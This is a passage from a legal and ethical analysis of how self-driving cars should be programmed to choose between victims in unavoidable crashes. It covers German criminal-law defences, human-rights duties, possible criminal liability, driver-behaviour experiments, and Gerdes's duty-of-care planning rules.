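In 2017 the Spanish criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila based such an argument on the principles behind sections 34 and 35. Like Santoni de Sio, he thinks criminal law is a better guide than surveys or totals, but he relies on the German tradition and works out its logic in more detail.

Coca-Vila first rejects cars that always favour their occupants. Carmakers have a commercial reason to offer them, and human drivers often save themselves by instinct. He treats the proposal as a form of ethical egoism, the view that an action is right if it best serves the person who acts. He cites a rule from Roman private law that a misfortune nobody caused stays with the person it strikes. If a rock falls in front of the car, the car may not shift the danger from its occupant to a cyclist. The occupant also chose to travel by car and has to accept some of the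 consequences. The occupant's wishes can still count when no third party would be harmed.

He also rejects programs that minimise total harm, although he admits that they look plausible. He argues that people in a liberal legal system are free agents with their own rights and responsibilities, and that a gain for society as a whole is not enough to justify harming one of them. On this reading, section 34 rests on solidarity. People must sometimes accept a small loss to spare someone else a much greater one, but they have no duty to give up their lives for strangers.

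Coca-Vila applies the same reasoning to numbers. He thinks a lifeguard who can save either two swimmers in one place or one in another may choose freely, because the second swimmer in the pair does not weaken the lone swimmer's claim. He even rejects a lottery weighted in favour of the larger group, which puts him close to Taurek.

His test for crashes can be set out in four steps:

1. If somebody is responsible for the danger, that person must bear more of it than others.
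2. If nobody is, the danger stays with whoever it would strike in the expected course of events.
3. The car may shift the danger to an uninvolved person only if that person would suffer far less harm.
4. If the danger already threatens several people equally, the duties towards them are equal, and the car may spare either side.

In the standard case, the car's expected course leads to the three pedestrians in its lane, so it brakes and does not steer onto the pavement. If the brakes fail, it still stays in its lane, even if thirty people are there. If pedestrians are instead scattered across an open road and the car can steer but not brake, Coca-Vila thinks that all of them face the danger, including those the car would miss if it held its course. Lane markings can change this, because they give other people a reason to expect the car to stay in its lane.

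The test's main difficulty is deciding whose danger it is. Falling rocks are bad luck, but in the standard case the threat to the pedestrians is the car itself, which somebody built and somebody chose to ride in. If the brakes fail because of a defect, the first step seems to assign the danger to the carmaker, who is not at the scene to bear it. It might then be fairer for the occupant to bear the danger than for the pedestrians, for instance by having the car steer into a wall. Coca-Vila's remark that choosing to drive brings responsibilities supports this, but an occupant who only bought a ride is hardly to blame for the defect.

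A strength of the test is that it depends on who was already exposed to the danger, not on whether the car "acts" or "does nothing". Coca-Vila denies that the distinction between acting and doing nothing decides such conflicts.

### Whether the rules fit a choice made months earlier

Sections 34 and 35 were written for people who respond to a danger in front of them. A programmer sets the weights in a trajectory planner perhaps a year before the crash and may never learn who was hit.

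The first obstacle is that the danger must be present. Universität Trier's *Übersicht*, a teaching sheet on section 34, counts a danger as present if it could turn into harm at any time. This includes lasting dangers, such as a building that might collapse today or next month, as long as someone must act at once to avert them. This is broader than "imminent", the word in the older English translation of section 34 that University of Nottingham's *Necessity* reproduces. Even so, a collision that may happen next year on an unknown street is hard to describe as present.

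German lawyers have faced a similar problem with devices that defend property, such as an electrified fence. They commonly judge the device by the situation when it takes effect rather than when somebody installs it. A court could treat a planner the same way and find a present danger at the moment the car steers.

The personal excuse in section 35 fails more clearly, since programmers are in no danger themselves and the people they save are strangers. The supra-statutory excuse covers strangers, but it was meant for people trapped in a conflict, whereas a programmer can ask for advice, postpone the release or resign. Among German scholars, Jan Joerden considers such a programmer culpable, while Armin Engländer thinks an excuse is possible.

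Programming the choice in advance also blurs the line between acting and omitting. A human driver who freezes at the wheel arguably does nothing to choose a victim, but a programmer acts either way, because holding the steering straight takes a command, just as turning it does. If swerving kills one person and staying in lane kills three, the programmer has written the instruction for both. The principle that a duty not to kill outranks a duty to rescue therefore loses much of its force.

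Schuster makes the same point about hospitals. Switching off a patient's ventilator looks like an act, but an engineer could design a ventilator that stops every hour unless a doctor presses a button. Letting it stop would then look like an omission, although the patient dies in the same way. It would be odd if the doctor's guilt depended on how the ventilator was designed. The distinction between act and omission is similarly doubtful for a planner that issues new commands ten times a second.

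### Whether unknown victims have a safe position

The principle that protects people who are already safe is harder to set aside, and it is the one that matters most to the person on the pavement. Schuster argues that nobody is already safe when the car is programmed. Neither the programmer nor any given person can know whether that person will one day be the lone pedestrian or one of the three in the road.

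In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already examined a program that weighs victims against each other to reduce the number and severity of injuries. The dangers they consider include using the victims as mere instruments and raising the risk for certain groups. Schuster adopts their answer to the first danger, which is that the program was also meant to protect the person it later sacrifices, so that person is not used only as a tool for saving others.

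Not knowing who the victim will be cannot by itself justify the programmer's choice. Someone who poisons a jar of baby food in a supermarket doesn't know who will eat it, and no particular child is in danger at that moment, but it is still murder if a child dies. The programmer is said to differ because the program lowers everyone's risk, so the argument depends on whether it does.

The Ethics Commission's version of this argument had the same weakness. People who walk a lot but seldom step into the road may be worse off with a car that leaves its lane than with one that stays in it.

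It also matters what the program is compared with. Schuster emphasises that automated cars could greatly reduce deaths, and notes that human error is considered the cause of 88% of accidents in Germany. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has the following deaths a year:

| Who or what drives | Deaths in the road | Deaths on the pavement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
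| Automated cars that stay in lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Automated cars that may steer onto the pavement | 17 | 2 | 19 |

Everybody, including people on the pavement, is safer with automated cars than with human drivers, whether or not the cars are programmed to steer onto the pavement. But nearly all of the improvement comes from automation itself. Steering onto the pavement saves three more people and kills two who would have lived. Only this steering needs a justification, and the general benefits of self-driving cars cannot justify it.

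The aircraft ruling is another problem for the argument. The Aviation Security Act was also a general rule that parliament made before anyone knew which plane would be hijacked. A supporter could have argued that any citizen might one day be in the plane or the stadium, and that the rule lowered the average risk. The Federal Constitutional Court still protected the unknown future passengers, and it let frequent flyers sue at once because they could not be expected to wait to become victims.

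Kirchmair tries to distinguish the two cases. He suggests that all road users belong to one community that shares a common danger, whereas airline passengers and stadium visitors do not. He also stresses that shooting down a plane means deliberately killing innocent people whose death is almost certain, while a planner compares probabilities of harm. The second difference is more convincing and applies to nearly all ordinary driving, but it is smaller when the brakes fail and the car turns towards a visible person at 70 km/h.

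Timing is also a problem, because section 34 requires a present danger, which most plausibly exists at the moment of the crash. By then, the pedestrian on the pavement holds a safe position. At the moment of programming, the pedestrian does not yet hold that position, but there is no present danger either. It seems too convenient for a defence to take the danger from one moment and the legal positions from the other.

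### From hospital triage to a collision of duties

Schuster avoids this problem by relying on the collision of duties instead of section 34. This is an unwritten German defence for someone who has two duties of equal rank and can fulfil only one. A father who can reach only one of his two drowning children commits no crime by letting the other drown. The reasoning comes from Roman law, which held that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

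He develops the idea with two hospital cases from the COVID-19 pandemic:

- Five patients arrive together and only two ventilators are free. The doctor has five equal duties, can fulfil two, and may choose.
- Every ventilator is in use, one of them by an 83-year-old. A 35-year-old father with a better chance of survival arrives. The doctor may not disconnect the older man, who already has his place and has stopped looking for another hospital.

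A car that swerves onto the pavement resembles the second case, because it takes away somebody's safety. Schuster argues that programming the car resembles the first, because nobody has a place yet.

A collision of duties usually involves two duties to help. A programmer instead faces two prohibitions, since the program must not kill the three and must not kill the one. The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff held that prohibitions can never collide, because a person can obey all of them by doing nothing. Schuster replies with the example of a panicking crowd that pushes someone forward until they must step on one of two fallen people. A pilot who must crash into one of two buildings is in the same position, and the law cannot forbid every option a person has.

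This is close to Foot's account of the tram driver, who must break a duty not to kill, whichever track he takes. The comparison is good once the car is moving and cannot stop.

The argument from impossibility is weaker for the programmer, who could obey both prohibitions by declining to write the software. Schuster accepts this difference but answers that nothing would be gained, because people would go on dying in crashes with human drivers. He is probably right about the consequences, but his answer relies once again on the benefits of automation rather than on impossibility.

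A collision of equal duties also leaves the choice free, so a program may steer towards the one person, stay in its lane or toss a coin. To show that the car should save the greater number, Schuster needs his further argument about lowering risk. He draws on the idea of permitted risk, under which the law accepts certain dangers, such as licensed road traffic, because everyone benefits from the freedom they bring. His example is seat belts, which make things worse in about 1% of accidents but save lives in many more.

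A seat belt endangers the same person it protects, whereas a swerve may protect one group and endanger another. Permitted risk also applies most naturally to negligence. German law treats a killing as intentional if the actor foresaw a possible death and accepted it, and a programmer who writes a rule for this situation can hardly deny foreseeing that someone might die. Schuster sees the difficulty but thinks a program that reduces the danger for everyone does not create a legally disapproved risk.

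His preferred program would consider both how many people are in danger and how severe the danger is to each, but ignore age, sex and profession. He thinks it unfair to make an uninvolved person suffer for somebody else's recklessness, so the program would also count it against people, except children, if they caused the danger.

### The case for calling it unlawful killing

Many German authors reject this line of argument. Engländer, Joerden and Volker Erb, among others, apply the rules for human drivers to programs unchanged. The driver of a full school bus may not run over a pedestrian on the pavement to avoid a fatal obstacle, though the law may excuse a driver who does. They argue that if this swerve is unlawful, nobody may program it either. Anyone who does could be charged with intentional killing under section 212 of the Criminal Code, which carries at least five years in prison.

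Their position has the advantage of consistency. A pedestrian on the pavement has the same right to life whether a person or a computer is steering. It would be strange if a company could gain permission to hit the pedestrian merely by deciding earlier, since the law usually treats a killing as worse when the killer had more time to think.

Schuster replies that nobody can program a car to let fate take its course, since even "straight ahead" is unclear on a bend. But the strict view requires only two rules. The first is that the car follows the path it was already due to take, as with the braking default. The second, which Coca-Vila supplies, determines who may be newly endangered.

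| Case | Strict view | Coca-Vila | Schuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pedestrians ahead, one on the pavement | Brake in lane | Brake in lane | Brake in lane |
| The same, with failed brakes | Stay in lane | Stay in lane | Steer, unless the three caused the danger |
| Failed brakes, all four people spread across an open road | Stay on course | Either | Steer towards the one |

Schuster's answers in the table follow from his aim of sparing as many people as possible, but the collision doctrine does not require them and would also allow the car to stay in its lane. Staying in the lane is lawful on the strict view and very probably on Schuster's, whereas steering onto the pavement is lawful only on Schuster's. Until a court or parliament decides between them, a cautious manufacturer in Germany has good reason not to program the swerve, whatever it thinks about the ethics.

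### The state's duty to protect life

Kirchmair starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. He thinks criminal law is the wrong place to look for the rule. Kohler and Welzel asked whether to punish one person after an emergency. Both thought the person in their example should not be punished, but that does not show how a legislature should program millions of cars.

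Article 2 forbids states to kill people except in narrow circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights has also read it as requiring states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks they know or should know about. A state must regulate road traffic because it is dangerous, for example by limiting how much drivers may drink, but does not have to ban it. Kirchmair infers that states should allow self-driving cars if these make the roads much safer, but may not leave life-and-death settings to manufacturers.

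He then considers the state's options. If the state bans programs that save the larger group, it abandons people who could have lived. If it requires such programs, it shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group. Choosing at random leads to more deaths overall, and if the state sets no rule, private companies decide. Every option therefore needs a justification, and he thinks the duty to protect life may well favour saving the larger group, even when the death of someone in the smaller group is almost certain.

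Kirchmair's best support in the case law is *Finogenov v Russia* (2011). In 2002, Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to overpower terrorists holding hundreds of hostages, and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not itself breach the right to life (Article 2), because the hostages still had a real chance of survival, but that the badly planned rescue afterwards did. As Kirchmair admits, the main difference is that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, while swerving onto the pavement does nothing to help a pedestrian there.

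Some of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that the law punishes genocide differently from murder, so the number of deaths must matter somewhere. It does, but a heavier penalty for killing more people does not permit anyone to kill fewer. He also argues that if one life were worth as much as any number, the law could accept the extinction of humanity, because a single survivor cannot reproduce. That argument has little bearing on a choice between three pedestrians and one.

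Article 2 is a further obstacle, because it lists the purposes for which a state may use deadly force, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and avoiding a traffic accident is not among them. Kirchmair concludes that the Convention neither prohibits nor requires a program that saves the greater number, and that only a ruling from the Strasbourg court would clarify the matter. Until then, states probably have some room to decide for themselves.

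Germany may be less free than its neighbours to allow the killing of some people to save a larger group. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state had a duty to protect the people on the ground, but held that it may fulfil that duty only by means the constitution allows. A duty to save the larger group therefore cannot make a forbidden killing lawful. Kirchmair's argument has more force in countries such as Austria, whose constitution has no express guarantee of dignity like Germany's, although some Austrian lawyers reach the German result anyway.

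Fundamental rights also bind states directly and companies only indirectly. Von Ungern-Sternberg explains that a carmaker does not violate the constitution by writing a discriminatory program, but the state may fail in its duty by permitting one. She thinks states must outlaw programs that choose victims by race, sex or age. If a state required cars to swerve, it would itself be responsible for the resulting deaths, and the aircraft ruling would apply more directly than it does to a private company.

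### Who could be charged

If a self-driving car in Germany steered into a person on the pavement and killed them, prosecutors would first have to find out whether anyone chose that result. If the car's planner used explicit weights, they could look for whoever set the penalty for leaving the road. If it used a neural network trained on recorded driving, there might be no such decision, and prosecutors would be more likely to pursue a case of negligent homicide based on careless testing.

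The programmer is the most obvious defendant but often not the best one. Dozens of engineers may have worked on the planner, and the one who entered a number may have been following somebody else's policy. Managers who approved the policy knew more about its purpose and could have stopped it. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice held that directors who had jointly decided not to recall a harmful leather spray were each criminally liable for the injuries that followed. No director could avoid liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him. The same reasoning could apply to a board that approves a crash policy.

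German criminal law punishes only human beings, so the company could not be convicted of killing anyone. Authorities can still fine it under the law on regulatory offences, by up to €10 million for an intentional crime by its managers, and can also take the profits. In England, a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior management organised its activities was a gross breach of a duty of care.

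A passenger who neither wrote the program nor controlled the steering faces little risk of criminal liability. The risk is greater for an owner who alters the software so that the car always protects them at other people's expense. Coca-Vila leaves open whether section 35 could excuse such an owner. It probably could not, because the owner is in no present danger when altering the software. German law also requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have a human technical supervisor who can deactivate them remotely. A supervisor who ignored a warning could be charged with negligence, but one who had only half a second to react could not have prevented the harm.

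Official approval would help all of these defendants but not fully protect them. Under section 17 of the Criminal Code, a person acts without guilt if they mistakenly believed their conduct was lawful and could not have avoided the mistake. A manager would have a fairly strong claim to this defence if the regulator had examined and approved the exact crash policy, but a weaker one if it had granted only a general operating permit, especially now that many scholars have warned that the swerve may be a crime.

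As of late 2026, no court seems to have ruled on a program that chose between victims, and there appears to be no known prosecution for such a choice. The criminal cases about automated cars have concerned other failings. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise admitted giving the authorities a false report about a San Francisco crash in which its car had dragged an injured pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

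A prosecutor bringing the first case would need evidence that the car had another option and that its software rejected it. The planner's records could provide this if the manufacturer stored the rejected trajectories and their scores. A human driver leaves no comparable record of a split-second decision.

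## Whether human drivers' priorities are a defensible default

Self-driving cars may not need a new rule, because they could have the same priorities as human drivers. This could mean copying what drivers actually do in an emergency, or holding the car to what the law expects of a careful and competent driver. These can require opposite things, though people often treat them as one proposal. A driver who swerves into a cyclist to escape an oncoming lorry may be doing what many drivers would do, but the law does not expect it.

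### Emergency choices in virtual reality

To copy drivers' priorities, engineers first need to know how drivers choose. Researchers cannot stage fatal crashes, so they simulate them in virtual reality. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear a headset and drive a simulated car. Obstacles appeared out of fog in one or both lanes, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. Each person made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

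A simple model described most of the choices. It gives each obstacle a single value and turns the difference between two values into a probability:

P(sparing A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

The model assigns a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so it predicts that drivers choosing between them would spare the boy 65.5% of the time. It predicted about 92% of choices correctly when people had four seconds to decide, but only 81% when they had one.

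Much of that drop probably came from simple mistakes. When one lane was empty, participants still hit the obstacle in the other lane 2.8% of the time with four seconds to respond and 12.0% with one. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly". They still want cars to match human decisions, but then cars should match the slower ones, which drivers rarely have time to make in a real emergency.

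In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) tested a case very close to the standard one. Their 189 participants drove a virtual car at 36 km/h towards a group of two to seven adults in the street, and could avoid them only by driving onto a pavement where one adult stood. The car had no brakes, so the test most resembles the brake-failure case. Most participants drove onto the pavement whatever the size of the group, and did so more consistently when it had at least three people. On an ordinary two-lane road, only 7 of the 189 hit two people instead of one. The pavement therefore made little difference, although the researchers had expected people to protect pedestrians there.

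Results were very different when drivers had less time. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews a simulator study in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Of those who had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% spared the five, compared with 89% in an earlier trolley experiment that allowed four seconds. When drivers could avoid hitting anyone, only 62.5% avoided the group. The sample is tiny, but nobody prefers hitting five people to hitting none, so the other drivers must have failed to see the clear path or to take it in time.

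### Whether drivers protect themselves

Experiments do not clearly support the common assumption that drivers instinctively save themselves. On a virtual mountain road, Faulhaber and colleagues let participants spare a group by driving off a cliff. According to the best-fitting model, most people would do so once the group reached five. In one study that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 40 people refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios in which they were certain to die themselves. In another they review, none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves. In a third, with 60 participants, time pressure made self-sacrifice more common, which is the opposite of what a self-protective reflex would produce.

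*Willingness to take responsibility* used surveys about a car that announces its plan and lets the driver take over. It reports that 88.2% of participants took control when the car was going to sacrifice the driver to save pedestrians. But 77.4% took over even when the car's plan matched their own intention, so some of those who overrode the plan to sacrifice them may have wanted to make the decision themselves rather than to survive.

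Participants also had little reason to assume that the pedestrians they hit would die. Some told Faulhaber's team that the car seemed too slow to kill anyone, and that they had hit the group because they expected only injuries. That expectation was reasonable. On Rosén and Sander's curve, a pedestrian hit at 36 km/h has about a 2.5% chance of dying, so hitting seven people would cause about 0.18 expected deaths, and driving off a cliff could easily cause more.

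### Braking and swerving on real roads

Recordings from real cars avoid some of these problems. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 286 events in which a driver was closing in on another vehicle. The events came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 drivers over nearly 40 million miles. The driver braked in 255 events and steered in 31. Reviewers who watched the videos judged that 180 of the drivers had a feasible escape path, so at least 149 braked when they could have steered.

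But only eight of these events ended in a crash, so the data mostly describe emergencies that drivers resolved. They also cannot show whom a driver would choose to hit, because they exclude pedestrians and cyclists. Police records cover more serious crashes but are less reliable about what the driver did. An analysis of one national database found no avoidance response in 68% of crashes. Sarkar and colleagues doubt this figure, because in-car recordings show that most drivers brake or steer before a crash.

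Drivers behave differently when they are leaving the road. *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes* used data from crash recorders and found that steering was the most common response, followed by braking. Those who braked slowed by 0.41 g on average (about 4 m/s²), half of what the car in the standard case can do. If that car reacted in 0.2 seconds but braked only this hard, it would hit the three pedestrians at 57 km/h instead of 40, and each one's risk of dying would rise from about 4% to 15% on Rosén and Sander's curve. Drivers may brake harder for a pedestrian than when they drift off the road, but there is no reason to copy weak braking in either situation.

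### What the experiments cannot show

With brakes, participants in Faulhaber's virtual emergencies could easily have stopped in time. The car travelled at 10 m/s, and they had four seconds to decide before it covered the last 15 m without their control, so they first saw the people from about 55 m away. A real driver who took a full second to react could have stopped in about 16 m. The researchers removed the brakes to force a choice, which is reasonable for studying moral preferences, but it prevented participants from braking, as most of the drivers in Sarkar's recordings did.

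Participants also knew that a choice was coming, because they had practised the controls, heard a sound when it was time to decide, and faced one dilemma after another. A driver on a real road may be thinking about something else when a child runs out. Drivers in real danger also fear death, injury and prosecution, which no ethical experiment can fully reproduce. Pucci and Gagliardi report that critics find some of these virtual scenes too artificial to reveal real behaviour, while others worry that convincing ones could traumatise people.

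*How does the method change what we measure?* found that people make largely the same choices in a headset as in a written survey. The paper presents this as support for both methods, but it is also a reason to doubt that the headset captures reflexes, since answering a questionnaire doesn't involve any. The experiments with longer decision times probably measure people's opinions about whom to hit, which surveys had already studied with far larger samples.

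A neural network trained on recorded driving can learn to follow lanes and give way, because millions of miles contain plenty of examples. But even in 40 million miles, Sarkar's team found only eight usable crashes of the type they studied. The network has very little human behaviour to copy when every manoeuvre hurts somebody, so its response depends mostly on how it extrapolates from ordinary traffic.

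### The case for copying drivers

Supporters of copying human drivers' priorities can argue that road users already know roughly how drivers behave and might be alarmed by a car with different priorities. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* notes that several studies suggest people want humans and machines to make similar choices in these dilemmas.

However, these studies measure what people think drivers and cars ought to do, and people can want both to choose well without wanting cars to imitate drivers' mistakes. The evidence is also mixed, since Faulhaber and colleagues cite research in which participants expected cars to minimise harm more consistently than humans do. Copying drivers also does not make a car predictable, because a pedestrian cannot know which way a startled driver will swerve but can learn that a car will brake in its lane.

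Another argument for copying human drivers' priorities is that it leaves nobody worse off than today. Pedestrians already share the road with drivers who may protect themselves first, so a car with the same priority takes nothing away from them. Reed (2021) quotes a report for the European Commission that sets a similar minimum condition, which is that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm to their users or other road users compared with a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving.

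This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't a reason to copy human drivers' priorities, because it limits the total harm to each group and leaves open how a car should choose in a particular crash. A fleet that had 80% fewer crashes could meet it with almost any priorities. Suppose a car could spare a cyclist without making anyone else worse off, but hits them because a human driver would have. The cyclist has an obvious complaint, even though they are no worse off than they would have been with a human driver.

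The third argument is that if people refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, and more people may die as a result. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) cites a 2016 study in which most consumers preferred to buy cars that put their occupants first, but it argues that manufacturers may not systematically favour their occupants over people in other vehicles, even if they lose sales as a result.

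That seems right as a limit on what a company may do to win customers, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about delay. If a selfish setting killed two more people a year and faster adoption saved fifty, someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would accept the setting. But the argument depends on buyers staying away without the setting, and surveys are weak evidence that they would. It also supports favouring occupants only as far as buyers insist on it, whether or not human drivers behave that way.

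### Why a reflex is a poor model

The law may excuse a frightened driver who harms a pedestrian to escape death, but the excuse does not justify the act. It depends on the driver's fear, which a programmer at a desk does not share, so programming a car to act the same way would cause the same harm without the excuse.

A reflex also may not express any priority. Suppose a lorry veers in from the right and a driver jerks the wheel to the left, where a cyclist is riding. The driver has not ranked their own life above the cyclist's, and may not have known the cyclist was there. If an engineer copied this reaction into the software as the rule "occupant before cyclist", every car would deliberately apply a ranking that the driver never made.

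If the car has detected the cyclist, it would also have to discard that information to behave like the surprised driver. Its sensors cover all directions at once, and its planner can compare many paths in the time a driver needs to move a foot to the brake.

Some human preferences would be illegal to copy. Faulhaber's participants tended to spare younger people, as did respondents to the Moral Machine, but German law forbids programming a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer could drop the preference for younger people and keep the one for larger groups. It would then need another standard to decide which human preferences deserve copying, and the car's priorities would be justified by that standard rather than by the fact that humans share them.

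### The careful and competent driver

The legal standard avoids many of these problems because it describes how people should drive. In Britain, a person commits careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving if it falls far below. The same standard applies to less able drivers, including learners.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar test to self-driving cars. It requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes as central to the new system. The aim is for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

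Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, announced a consultation on the ten draft principles to Parliament on 17 June 2026. It ran until 9 September. Ministers will use the final statement to decide which vehicles to authorise and to assess each year how well the fleets perform. They expect the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). BIBA (2026) notes that the government has also published research on what the public understands by "careful and competent" driving.

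A required level of safety does not determine whom a car should hit when harm is unavoidable. A regulator can check safety by counting injuries over millions of miles, and such cases are so rare that they would hardly affect the total. Two fleets could have the same safety record even if one always stayed in its lane and the other steered towards the smaller group.

Courts have said more about individual emergencies, but they accept a wide range of reactions from drivers. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a car cut in front of a coach in Hong Kong. The coach driver braked and swerved, and the coach skidded across the central reservation into a bus. The Privy Council held that he had not been negligent, because a court must judge a driver's reaction by the emergency he faced. It would probably have reached the same result if he had only braked. This tolerance is fair to a person with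 a second to react, but it does little to help a programmer choose between braking alone and also swerving.

### Gerdes's duties to each road user

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, has tried to derive more precise instructions from the law. He treats driving as a social contract in which road users owe each other a duty of care. American drivers must act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their speed. Gerdes argues that a car that reliably does the same has also met its ethical obligations.

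*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes co-wrote, turns this idea into rules for a trajectory planner. The car owes a strict duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision, obeying the rule would cause more harm, and breaking it does not violate the car's duty to anyone else. Otherwise it must obey explicit traffic rules. Where the law calls for judgement, it may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

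The planner applies these rules with two main boundaries around the car. The larger one, the duty-of-care envelope, marks the smallest distance that the car should normally keep from others. Its size depends on speed, road surface, the type of road user and how hard the car can brake and steer. The smaller one, the collision envelope, lies at or just beyond the bodywork. (A third boundary concerns only the passengers' comfort.) If the planner predicts that somebody will cross the collision envelope, it looks for a path in this order:

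1. Avoid the collision, obey the traffic rules and keep the proper distance from everyone.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the rules, but come closer than normal to the person already in danger.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking a traffic rule, without coming too close to anyone else, and return to lawful driving or a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
4. If no such path exists, brake and steer as hard as necessary to soften the collision, still keeping the proper distance from everyone else.

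In the paper's main example, a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line that drivers may not cross. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses the pedestrian. If there is an oncoming vehicle, the car stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian. The car does not compare how badly each person would be hurt or count the people in the oncoming vehicle.

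Requiring the car to look for a clear way round before it accepts a collision is more useful to an engineer than "drive carefully", and case law supports it. A Texas court held in *Leming v Texas* (2016) that drivers may leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it, if it is prudent to do so. A California appeal court had already gone further in 1959, holding that ordinary care can require swerving as well as braking. The rules therefore allow more than a strict braking default.

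The main weakness is that the rules give too much protection to people who are not yet in danger. Suppose the car could miss all three pedestrians by passing one metre from a fourth person, whose duty-of-care envelope is 1.5 metres. The fourth person would be frightened but unhurt. The rules still forbid the manoeuvre because it would bring somebody new inside the envelope, so the car hits the three pedestrians. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that too large an envelope can remove useful escape routes. A smaller one would help here, but it would also let the car pass closer to people when nobody's life depends on it. It would be better to shrink the envelope when the alternative is a collision.

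The rules also give little guidance when several people are already in the car's path. If three people stand on the left of the lane and one on the right, the car owes all four the same duty and cannot fulfil it to all of them. "Soften the collision" could mean hitting fewer people or hitting someone more slowly. The paper counts any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so it provides no way to compare these options. Its claim to resolve dilemmas "cleanly" is true only when one side is still out of danger.

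The paper also cites Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem as rejecting solutions that violate one person's rights for the greater good. But in that article she allowed the bystander to turn the trolley, so her later view fits the paper better.

### Both proposals in the standard case

| Case | Copying drivers | Careful and competent driver | Gerdes's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pedestrians ahead, one on the pavement | Probably brake | Brake in lane | Brake in lane |
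| The same, with failed brakes | Steer onto the pavement, if the experiments are a guide | Probably stay in lane | Stay in lane |
| Empty parked car in place of the person on the pavement | Probably steer into it | May steer into it | Unclear |

A rule that copies human drivers would rest on different kinds of evidence depending on whether the brakes work. Sarkar's recordings suggest that drivers brake when they can, but those drivers were approaching vehicles. For failed brakes, the evidence comes from Faulhaber's participants, who had much more time to think than drivers do. Under real pressure, a driver in either situation might do nothing.

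A careful driver would probably have been going slower than 70 km/h on a street with pedestrians. Once the three step out, that driver brakes, and has no good legal reason to aim at somebody on the pavement. The driver has a better legal reason to hit the parked car, because the law usually allows people to damage property to save lives.

Gerdes's rules are unclear about the parked car. They protect "road users", and an empty car is arguably not one. But the paper also concludes that a car "will not intentionally create another collision to resolve the first". Taken literally, this would make the car hit three pedestrians to avoid hitting a parked car. The necessity defence, which the paper relies on elsewhere, weighs one harm against another and would not lead to that result. The rules need an explicit exception that lets the car hit property to avoid hitting people, with a limit on the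 risk to its own occupant.

### Cars that outperform every driver

Supporters of copying human drivers want a self-driving car to keep the driver's priorities and react faster. But drivers have shown no priorities in situations that end before they can respond, as the standard case would for many of them. The car therefore has no priorities to copy in cases where only it is fast enough to choose.

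As cars improve, these cases may make up a larger share of the remaining crashes. A better car avoids most collisions, and in some of the others it has time to choose a path when a human driver would not, which makes its developer responsible for a choice that drivers have not faced.

The careful and competent driver is still a useful minimum standard. The British test requires cars to be at least as safe as that driver, so regulators can still demand more. But the test becomes less informative once every car on sale passes easily. If a careful human would see a child behind a van from 10 m, one company's cars can detect the child from 15 m and another's from 30 m, a court or regulator would learn more by comparing the weaker system with the better one than with the human.

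Gerdes's approach adapts more easily because it starts from what other people are entitled to expect. A pedestrian's claim that a car should not endanger them does not depend on how fast the car can compute. Greater ability does change what the car must do to respect that claim. If its planner can find a clear path in a tenth of a second, the car must take it. But the duty does not settle which of two people to hit when both are already in the way, however capable the car becomes.

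## Cooperation between car owners and between cars

The rules so far cover how a single car should treat the people around it, but their effects can depend on other cars. An owner whose car would sacrifice its passenger to save a group may wonder whether other people's cars would do the same. Cars that exchange messages can sometimes make a crash less severe than any of them could alone.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

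Many people approve of cars that minimise deaths but would rather not ride in them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found this pattern in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. *Science* published a version in 2016.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
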